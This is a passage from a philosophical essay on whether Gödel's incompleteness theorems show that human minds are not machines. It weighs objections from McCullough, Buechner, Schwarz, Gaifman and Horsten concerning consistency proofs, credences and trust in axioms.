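He might reply that believing differs from asserting, so he can know Whiteley's sentence privately without asserting it. McCullough's *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995) addresses this reply with a thought experiment. Someone must answer questions by pressing a "yes" or a "no" button, and the experimenter asks, "Will you push the 'no' button?" An honest subject cannot press either button. They may know that the answer is no, but they cannot convey it. The experimenter then replaces the buttons with probes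 that read the subject's beliefs and flash a "yes" or a "no" light, and asks whether the "no" light will flash. If the subject believes that it won't, it flashes. The subject can no longer know the answer privately, and thinking harder does not help. If a dial that displays credences replaces the two lights, the question "Will the dial ever go above one half?" gives the subject a sentence much like U.

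One could also reply that Whiteley's sentence is about a person, whereas Lucas and Penrose are interested in arithmetic. McCullough answers that if science ever produces a mathematical theory of the brain, a mathematical formula will be able to express which sentences an idealised human would find unassailably true. Diagonalisation then gives a purely mathematical sentence that is true if and only if such a human does not find it unassailably true. If people were bound to believe in their own soundness, as Penrose thinks, they would have to accept this sentence, which would make it false.

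This argument does not require the brain to be computable. Gödel's first theorem also applies to theories whose theorems no program can list, as long as the theories can define their own theorems. McCullough gives the example of a theory whose axioms are those of ZFC together with every truth of arithmetic. No program can list its theorems, but set theory can define them, so the theory has a Gödel sentence and does not prove its own consistency. The set of all truths of arithmetic escapes the theorem because arithmetic cannot define that set.

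The same is true of a person's credences if no program can compute them but set theory can define them. In that case, there is a sentence of set theory equivalent to "this person's credence in this sentence never exceeds one half". This case differs slightly from the inductor's because there may be no calculation that reveals when the credence does exceed one half, so the person has to notice by introspection.

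Only a mind beyond any mathematical description could avoid all sentences of this kind. McCullough points out that Penrose's argument, if it worked, would support the much stronger conclusion that the human mind is beyond any such description. Penrose rejects that conclusion, since he wants a science of the mind that uses non-computable physics. I think this objection is decisive against using U, or a sentence like it, to separate people from machines.

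### Buechner's objections to Putnam

The comparison with people is a weaker objection to Putnam, because he never claimed that people can do something no machine can. Buechner distinguishes the claim that the mind is not a machine from the claim that nobody could justify a theory of which machine it is. Putnam's argument supports at most the second. People might be machines that cannot justify the correct theory of themselves. A mind with no computational description would face the same obstacle if someone proposed P as an account of its reasoning.

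Buechner also doubts that Putnam can construct CL. Diagonalisation requires the language of arithmetic to express "evidence", "acceptance" and "justified", and nobody has shown that it can. An opponent might answer that if arithmetic cannot express justification, no program captures it either, so Putnam's conclusion holds anyway. Buechner replies that a notion can be formalisable without being expressible in arithmetic.

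I think he is wrong about this, at least when P is a program. Arithmetic can define every relation that a program can check, including "P accepts sentence number m on evidence number e". CL mentions only what P accepts. Justification comes in through the assumption that P captures it, an assumption Putnam makes in order to refute. The objection does not arise for the sentence U, because prices are numbers.

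Buechner's most ambitious objection is that Putnam's argument leads to an absurdity. Suppose Gödel's theorems apply to every method of inquiry. Then no method can prove its own consistency, and if we use another method to prove it, that method's consistency is also in question. So every method might be inconsistent, and for any conclusion we reach, there might be an equally valid argument for its negation. Buechner infers that no conclusion would be justified, including Putnam's, and that some methods of inquiry must therefore be exempt from Gödel's theorems.

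The step from "might be inconsistent" to "not justified" is the problem. A method that cannot prove its own consistency can still be very likely consistent, and people who use it can have good reasons for their beliefs. If the mere possibility of error removed all justification, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast. Buechner's own case against Lucas and Penrose depends on the same distinction, because he argues that a machine might establish the consistency of PA with less than mathematical certainty.

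Putnam considers the objection that his reasoning would also undermine PA, and replies that PA is different. Gerhard Gentzen proved its consistency by infinitary methods, and hardly anyone doubts it. Nobody has yet written P, so we have no such evidence about it and are in a state of "maximal ignorance". This is a fair reason to have no firm opinion about P, but not to think that our ordinary beliefs are unjustified, even if P turns out to describe how we reach them. Children, for example, have justified beliefs about where their shoes are long before they have any theory of justification.

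Buechner's better point is that, if Putnam is right, nobody can justify a complete theory of human reasoning with mathematical certainty, but no other science meets that standard either. With credences, a psychologist could be 95% sure that some program describes how people ought to reason. The psychologist could still allow that the program might overrate its own version of U at some point, which Putnam's step 4 was supposed to exclude.

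### Whether the argument is a paradox

Putnam blames the contradiction on the assumption that P formalises justified belief. But a similar contradiction arises without any P. Consider the sentence "nobody is ever justified in believing this sentence". If someone were justified in believing it, it would be false, and they could work this out and would no longer be justified. So it seems nobody is justified in believing it. Yet this is a good argument for the sentence, so we seem to be justified in believing it. No program or formal procedure is involved, so giving up the idea that we can formalise reason does not solve the problem.

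Schwarz makes this kind of objection to Lucas. The knower paradox derives a contradiction from the assumptions that knowledge implies truth and that we can always come to know a sentence by proving it from things we know. Lucas needs very similar assumptions to claim that he can see that G is true by following Gödel's reasoning. The contradiction follows whether or not the mind is a machine, so Schwarz thinks an argument against mechanism cannot rest on these assumptions. He attributes the problem to a subtle inconsistency in our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief, like the one in our concept of truth, although it rarely matters in practice.

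A commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out in April 2026 that if we replace "I know N" with "N is true and the sky is blue", the same reasoning proves that the sky is not blue. This suggests that truth may be causing all the trouble, and that the knower paradox may be little more than the liar paradox, "this sentence is false", in a new form.

Schwarz had tried to avoid this with a version that uses belief instead of knowledge. It concerns the set of all sentences that follow in PA from the sentences I believe. If my beliefs are consistent with PA and a program can list them, then by Gödel's second theorem this set does not contain the arithmetical sentence stating that the set is consistent. Schwarz argued that the same holds even if no program can list my beliefs, provided that I believe that I believe each of them. He concluded that I cannot consistently believe that my mathematical beliefs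 are consistent.

The same commenter pointed out that someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 can also believe, as an ordinary fact about themselves, that their mathematical beliefs are consistent, without having any belief about the long arithmetical sentence that encodes this. Schwarz conceded that this is a gap in the argument, though he still suspects that there is a real paradox. This version also assumes that the beliefs are consistent with one another, and they may not be if a belief is merely a credence above a threshold.

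I find Schwarz's objection persuasive against arguments that use knowledge or unassailable belief, including Penrose's, but it does not show that a machine's credences are paradoxical. The construction of U uses only a program's output, not truth or knowledge, and it leads to no contradiction. As far as anyone can tell from the definition, the price could pass one half on some day or never pass it.

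## Whether seeing that a Gödel sentence is true is confident conjecture

People and machines have the same trouble with sentences about their own credences, so any difference between them must concern the ordinary Gödel sentence G of a system F. Lucas writes that we can see that G is true. Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, points out that F itself proves "if Con(F), then G", so a machine can derive this conditional too, and a person adds only the belief in Con(F).

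Whether a person sees that the Gödel sentence of F is true or only confidently conjectures it depends on their grounds for believing that F is consistent. They might have a proof of Con(F) in another system, or know only that nobody has found a contradiction in F. They might also understand what the axioms mean, or be entitled to trust them because they already use them.

### Proof in another system

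Lucas pointed to Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof of Con(PA). Gentzen assigned an ordinal to each derivation in PA. Ordinals are numbers that continue the counting sequence beyond all the whole numbers. He showed how to turn any derivation of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal. If there were one such derivation, repeating this step would give an endless descending sequence of ordinals. But Gentzen's ordinals all lie below one called ε₀, and no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever, so PA is consistent. PA can prove this no-descent principle up to any particular ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself.

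Buechner describes Gentzen's proof as establishing Con(PA) by infinitely long derivations, and asks whether people have the infinite capacities that would require. This seems to be a misunderstanding. The proof is a finite text about an infinite ordering, and a program can check it if given the no-descent principle as an axiom. If the proof is a good reason for a person to believe Con(PA), that reason is available to a machine too.

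Many consistency proofs give little reason to be more confident in a system's consistency. If F* contains F and proves Con(F), a coherent reasoner is never more confident of F* than of F, so the proof gives no reason to raise the credence in Con(F). The proof of Con(PA) in second-order arithmetic is an example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas himself noticed that one can question the consistency of whatever such a proof relies on.

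Gentzen's proof is better in this respect. Apart from the no-descent principle for ordinals, it uses only very elementary arithmetic, with much less induction than PA, so his system does not contain PA. Someone who doubted PA's induction axioms but accepted the no-descent principle would learn something from the proof. There can't be many such people, because the principle is hardly more obvious than the axioms.

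### No contradiction so far

A machine can use the fact that nobody has found a contradiction as evidence, much as a mathematician uses evidence in Pólya's patterns. In *Which number theoretic problems can be solved in recursive progressions on Π11-paths* (1972), the logician Georg Kreisel considered whether such evidence could establish that a system is sound. According to Buechner, Kreisel called the idea a sham for two reasons.

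One difficulty was that logicians have little experience of judging systems in this way and no statistical principles for doing so. Such principles would have to distinguish evidence for the whole system from evidence for the part that people have used. This is hard even for PA. Any proof uses only finitely many axioms, and PA proves the consistency of each finite collection of its axioms. Mathematicians rarely need induction for properties with more than a few quantifiers, so their successful proofs are mostly evidence about a small fragment of PA.

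There is also a limit to how much an unsuccessful search for contradictions can raise our confidence that a system is consistent. Suppose a logician proposes a new system, and we have a credence of 0.8 that it is consistent, 0.18 that it has a contradiction specialists would find within fifty years, and 0.02 that it has one too deep for anyone to find. If fifty years pass without anyone finding a contradiction, our credence in its consistency rises to 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. Another thousand years of searching would not raise it further. For that, we would need a reason to think the system has no contradiction too deep to find, and searching can't provide one.

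Kreisel's other reason was that logicians had come to trust Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's system, *Principia Mathematica*, by reflecting on what its terms were supposed to mean rather than by studying the records of other systems.

These complaints show that inductive evidence for consistency is hard to weigh, but not that it is worthless. If finding a contradiction would lower our credence in Con(F), then looking where we thought there might be one and not finding it must raise that credence a little.

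### What the axioms mean

*The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) sets out a short argument for Con(PA) that comes from reflecting on meaning. Every axiom of PA is true and every rule of inference preserves truth, so every theorem is true. A contradiction is not true, so PA does not prove one.

The argument depends on our reasons for thinking that the axioms are true. A natural number is anything we can reach from zero by repeatedly taking the next number. If zero has some property, and each number passes it on to the next, then every natural number has it. Someone who understands this has a reason to accept all the induction axioms at once, including those with so many quantifiers that nobody will ever use them. They also have a reason to expect no deep contradictions, which a search for contradictions cannot give them.

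Finitists accept particular numbers and calculations but don't treat the numbers as a completed infinite totality. *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* argues that they can't use the short argument. Unless they accept Gentzen's principle or a similar one, they should doubt even that PA proofs up to some enormous finite length are free of contradictions. For second-order arithmetic, the short argument also requires understanding arbitrary infinite sets of numbers, which we understand less clearly than the numbers themselves.

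Gaifman rejects the idea that people have an advantage here because they understand truth, whereas a machine only manipulates symbols. A richer system can define truth for the sentences of F and prove that every theorem of F is true, so a machine that works in the richer system can prove Con(F) by the same argument. The machine still needs the axioms of the richer system, so any human advantage would have to lie in how people come to accept axioms.

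### Trust in the axioms one uses

Penrose has more recently described the step to G as a matter of trust. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, considers a procedure that people use to establish Π1 sentences, such as checking proofs in F. If we trust this procedure, we must also trust that F is consistent, since otherwise F could prove that 2 = 3. Our trust in F therefore extends to G, although F does not prove G. Buechner reports that Penrose (2016), in *On Attempting to Model the Mathematical Mind*, holds that all proofs involve trust, because anyone who accepts a mathematical argument trusts that its rules are sound.

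Lucas had suggested something similar in 1976, that perhaps we have to assume our own consistency to think at all, much as we have to assume that nature is uniform. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we could need the assumption and still be inconsistent.

In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) gives a more detailed account of how trust might lead to knowledge. He imagines a mathematician who fully accepts the axioms of PA but has never thought about whether they are consistent.

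1. The mathematician notices that they accept all the axioms, including any induction axiom that someone might show them. They conclude that they are disposed to accept whatever PA proves.
2. They realise that if they derived a contradiction, their confidence in PA would collapse. They can now either become more cautious about PA or form the belief that it is consistent.
3. They work out how to express this belief in arithmetic, as Gödel did, and so come to believe Con(PA).

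Horsten thinks that a mathematician who remains fully confident in PA is entitled to believe Con(PA), and may even know it, without an independent justification. Others make stronger claims. *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022) holds that a justification for the axioms carries over to a reflection principle, roughly the claim that whatever the system proves is true. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) argues that anyone who accepts PA is rationally committed to Con(PA). It also argues that PA with Con(PA) added fits into the series of systems logicians find natural, while PA with "not Con(PA)" added does not.

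However, trust only passes on whatever support the axioms already have. Horsten gives the example of someone who believes everything a guru teaches only because they assume he is holy. If they notice that they are relying on him, they may come to believe that he is reliable, but they are not entitled to that belief.

Horsten also says that it would be irrational to give every axiom the highest credence and still regard a contradiction as possible. But the laws of probability allow this. In the limit, a logical inductor over PA has coherent credences that give each axiom probability 1 and Con(PA) a probability less than 1. The mathematician can go further because they think of the axioms as true of the ordinary numbers, with no extra elements. Horsten leaves open what justifies the axioms, but for PA the obvious candidate is an understanding of what they mean. So trust seems to be a way of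 using that understanding rather than a separate reason to believe Con(PA).

If the commitment to consistency were compulsory, it would help Lucas. If anyone with a justified belief in a formal system also had a justified belief in its consistency, then, as Horsten notes, nobody's justified beliefs about arithmetic could be exactly the theorems of a formal system, and no machine could match them. He thinks there is no convincing argument that the commitment is compulsory, because someone could reasonably accept PA and nothing more.

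According to Buechner, if a machine can trust a system in any meaningful sense, Penrose's account gives people no advantage over machines, so Penrose would have to show that machines cannot trust. A machine can easily reproduce part of trust. Gaifman observes that mathematicians show their acceptance of Con(F) by rejecting any hypothesis that would make F inconsistent. A machine confined to proofs in F can't do this, but a machine with a credence of 0.97 in Con(F) can treat such a hypothesis as almost certainly false.

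### Inconsistent systems by good logicians

Excellent logicians have wrongly believed that they understood their axioms. In 1893, Frege published the first volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, in which he tried to derive arithmetic from logic. One of his axioms, Basic Law V, implied that for every property there is a collection of exactly the things that have it. In 1902, Russell wrote to him that this leads to a contradiction, because the collection of all collections that do not belong to themselves would belong to itself if and only if it didn't.

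Frege had regarded Law V as a truth of logic, but he had written in his foreword that any dispute over his system would be about this law, so he was least confident about the law that turned out to be at fault. Most of his work on numbers was sound. The logician George Boolos later emphasised that Frege's arithmetic needs only one consequence of Law V: two properties have the same number of instances exactly when we can pair off their instances one to one. This principle is consistent if second-order arithmetic is. Frege's many successful proofs about numbers were therefore evidence for a consistent part of an inconsistent system, which is the possibility that worried Kreisel.

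The philosopher W. V. Quine designed the axioms of *Mathematical Logic* (1940) to avoid the known contradictions, including Russell's paradox. In 1942, J. Barkley Rosser derived a contradiction from them using a paradox older than Russell's, about the collection of all ordinals. Hao Wang found a repair, which Quine adopted in the 1951 edition. So the fact that a system appears to avoid the known paradoxes is only moderate evidence that it does. Similarly, Alonzo Church published his first system of logic in 1932, and Rosser and Stephen Kleene proved it inconsistent three years later.

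We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody has counted the systems that logicians have proposed, and some of those that survive may be inconsistent too. But the cases do show that we should be careful with new and very general principles about collections or functions, since every error came from one of these and not from the axioms of arithmetic.

### From PA to a program for one's own mathematics

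Raatikainen emphasises that our confidence in consistency is a matter of degree and varies greatly from system to system. If each system in a series contains the one before, a coherent reasoner's credence in consistency cannot rise along the series. How quickly it should fall depends on how well we understand the axioms.

For PA, "conjecture" is too weak a word. In September 2011, the mathematician Edward Nelson, who had long doubted the induction axioms, announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. Other mathematicians looked for the mistake. Within days Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk found one, and Nelson withdrew his claim. Few people seem to have worried about arithmetic in the meantime. Horsten quotes the philosopher Tyler Burge, who thinks that our belief in the consistency of arithmetic is knowledge and that no proof adds much to it. This seems right, although knowledge need not involve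 a credence of exactly 1.

The case for ZFC is also good. We can picture sets as forming in stages, where each set contains only things from earlier stages. Then no set belongs to itself, and there is no stage at which all sets are available, so Russell's collection never forms. This explains why the paradox doesn't arise, whereas Quine's restrictions mainly concerned the form of the sentences that define collections. But the picture is vaguer than our idea of the numbers, and it may not support every axiom. Horsten knows mathematicians who are not confident that nobody will ever find a contradiction in ZFC. He thinks they can reasonably accept ZFC a little less firmly and otherwise carry on.

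Logicians also study stronger axioms, which say that there are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Raatikainen suggests that our evidence for some of these axioms may be little more than that they seem to make sense and nothing has gone wrong so far. In the late 1960s, William Reinhardt proposed an especially strong axiom of this kind, which looked like a natural continuation of the earlier ones. In 1971, Kenneth Kunen published a proof that it contradicts ZFC. "Confident conjecture" is a fair description for the strongest axioms that remain, though "confident" may be too strong for some of them.

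Suppose someone gives me a program of several million instructions and says that it lists exactly the sentences I could ever prove. To show that I am not this program, Lucas's argument requires me to see that its system is consistent. If I accept ZFC, the system contains ZFC, so I should be no more confident that the system is consistent than that ZFC is, and I should be less confident because the program may contain mistakes.

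I also cannot rely on my trust in my own reasoning, because I may not recognise my reasoning in the program. For example, suppose a program lists the theorems of PA but adds "0 = 1" if it ever finds an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never finds such a number and lists exactly the theorems of PA. But someone who trusts PA and doesn't know whether the conjecture is true is not justified in trusting the program.

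A program for all of a person's mathematics would be much harder to understand, perhaps too hard for anyone to see that it is consistent. Putnam raised this objection, as did the philosophers Paul Benacerraf, in 1967, and David Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could help write down the program's Gödel sentence, which is easy, since a short program can construct the Gödel sentence of any system from a description of it. But they would still need a reason to believe the sentence.

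That leaves evidence such as the program's record, which may include proofs of every major theorem we know and no known errors. This is a good reason for confidence, but a machine can weigh reasons of this kind.

Lucas sometimes makes the stronger claim that a person can see the truth of the Gödel sentence of *any* consistent system. Raatikainen points out that Robinson arithmetic, a weak relative of PA without the induction axioms, refutes every false Π1 sentence, so adding a Π1 sentence S to it as an axiom gives a consistent system exactly when S is true. Someone who could recognise every consistent system, as this claim requires, could therefore also recognise every true Π1 sentence. Raatikainen sees no reason to believe that the human mind has this power.

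### Certainty or something less

Buechner uses the difference between certainty and weaker grounds for belief to argue that Gödel's theorems cannot distinguish people from machines. Let P be a program proposed as a complete description of human mathematics.

1. If we require mathematical certainty, which Buechner identifies with proof by mechanically checkable rules, then P cannot establish its own consistency.
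2. A person cannot do so by such a proof within P either. They could move to a stronger system, but they would then have to establish the consistency of that system, and so on without end.
3. If less than certainty is enough, a person may be able to establish that P is consistent, by statistical evidence or philosophical reflection, for example. But Gödel's theorems do not prevent a machine from doing the same.

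So at neither standard do the theorems show that a person can do something that the machine cannot.

Lucas could fairly object to this account of certainty. We can prove Con(PA) in one line by taking it as an axiom, and a machine can check the proof, but this makes nobody certain of Con(PA). People were also certain that 2 + 2 = 4 long before there were formal systems. But the argument does not need this account. Raatikainen puts a similar dilemma to Lucas, who thinks informal arguments can establish consistency. If these arguments are less than certain, they are compatible with mechanism. If they are as certain as a proof but nobody could formalise them even in principle, Lucas needs to explain how that is possible, and Gödel's theorems do not imply that it is.

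Buechner's third step shows only that a machine may have the same grounds as a person. He accepts that reflection on meaning might not be computable.

### What Lucas and Penrose would have to show

This possibility gives Lucas and Penrose their best reply. They can agree with Kreisel that people's belief in Con(PA) does not rest on statistics. A person who understands what a natural number is has a reason that covers every proof in PA, however long, whereas a machine that searches for contradictions knows only that it has not found one so far. If no program can reproduce this understanding, then a program's high credence in Con(PA) is a poor imitation of it.

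The first part of the reply is convincing for PA. But the comparison is unfair, because the machine can use Gentzen's proof, or the argument that all the axioms are true, as well as searches. Lucas and Penrose would have to show that no program could come to accept axioms for the reasons that people do.

The claim has to cover every system that people could in principle correctly recognise as sound, because a program can reproduce any finite list of systems they have already recognised. If some program can list all the axioms that people could come to accept by reflecting on their meaning, then people have no advantage over that program. Raatikainen points out that Lucas therefore needs people to use axioms that are somehow impossible to formalise, an idea Raatikainen finds baffling.

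Independent evidence for the non-computable physics that Penrose wants would support his reply. But he writes that his basic reason for expecting such physics is Gödel's theorems and what they imply about human understanding, so he cannot use the physics to defend his argument from those theorems.

He also answers cases like Frege's by saying that human errors are correctable, and that the argument concerns the ideals by which mathematicians judge their work rather than the mistakes they make along the way. This is reasonable, but it took a derivation of a contradiction to correct Frege, and a machine could in principle have found it too. If no such derivation is short enough for anyone to find, it is unclear how anyone would discover that an insight was mistaken.

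Even if people have an understanding that no program could reproduce, the Gödelian argument would need that understanding to extend to the long program proposed as a complete description of the human mind. Our understanding is clearest for PA, which nobody proposes as such a description.

### The limit that Gaifman thinks remains

Gaifman concludes that the argument against mechanism fails but that part of it survives. He calls a system "recognizably valid" if we can recognise that we should accept its theorems because it faithfully represents our mathematical reasoning. PA with its usual axioms is an example. Let T* be a consistent system that captures all the mathematical reasoning people are capable of.

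If T* were recognizably valid, we could infer by mathematical reasoning that it is consistent. T* would then have to prove Con(T*), which Gödel's second theorem rules out. So if there is such a system, we cannot recognize it as valid. Even the ideal mathematicians Gaifman allows for, who have unlimited time and memory, would be in the same position. Rewriting the program more clearly would not help either, because the argument applies to every program that lists the same theorems.

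The conclusion is that we may be machines, but if so, we cannot fully understand how our mathematical reasoning works. We might be able to read every instruction in our program and explain what it does, but we could not understand the program well enough to see, by mathematical reasoning, that everything it proves is true. This is close to the conclusion Gödel drew in 1951, and it resembles what remains of Putnam's argument about justified belief. Gaifman compares this limit to Spinoza's view that people feel free because they cannot grasp what determines their actions.

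We could still have other grounds for believing that T* is consistent. Gaifman suggests that a superior being might tell us, or that we might test the program and find that it proves all the major theorems and makes no mistakes. We could then have a credence of 0.95 in Con(T*), even though T* does not prove it. This would not refute the claim that T* captures our mathematical reasoning, because a belief based on testimony or testing does not come from mathematical reasoning. Gaifman adds that a computer can also receive evidence from its surroundings, and he leaves open how far the Gödelian argument applies to a computer that does.

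Mathematical reasoning may be hard to separate from other evidence. If Gödel was right that verifiable consequences can justify a new axiom, mathematicians might one day adopt Con(T*) because the program had such a good record. T* would then no longer include everything they accept as mathematics, but a machine with access to the same record could adopt the axiom as well.
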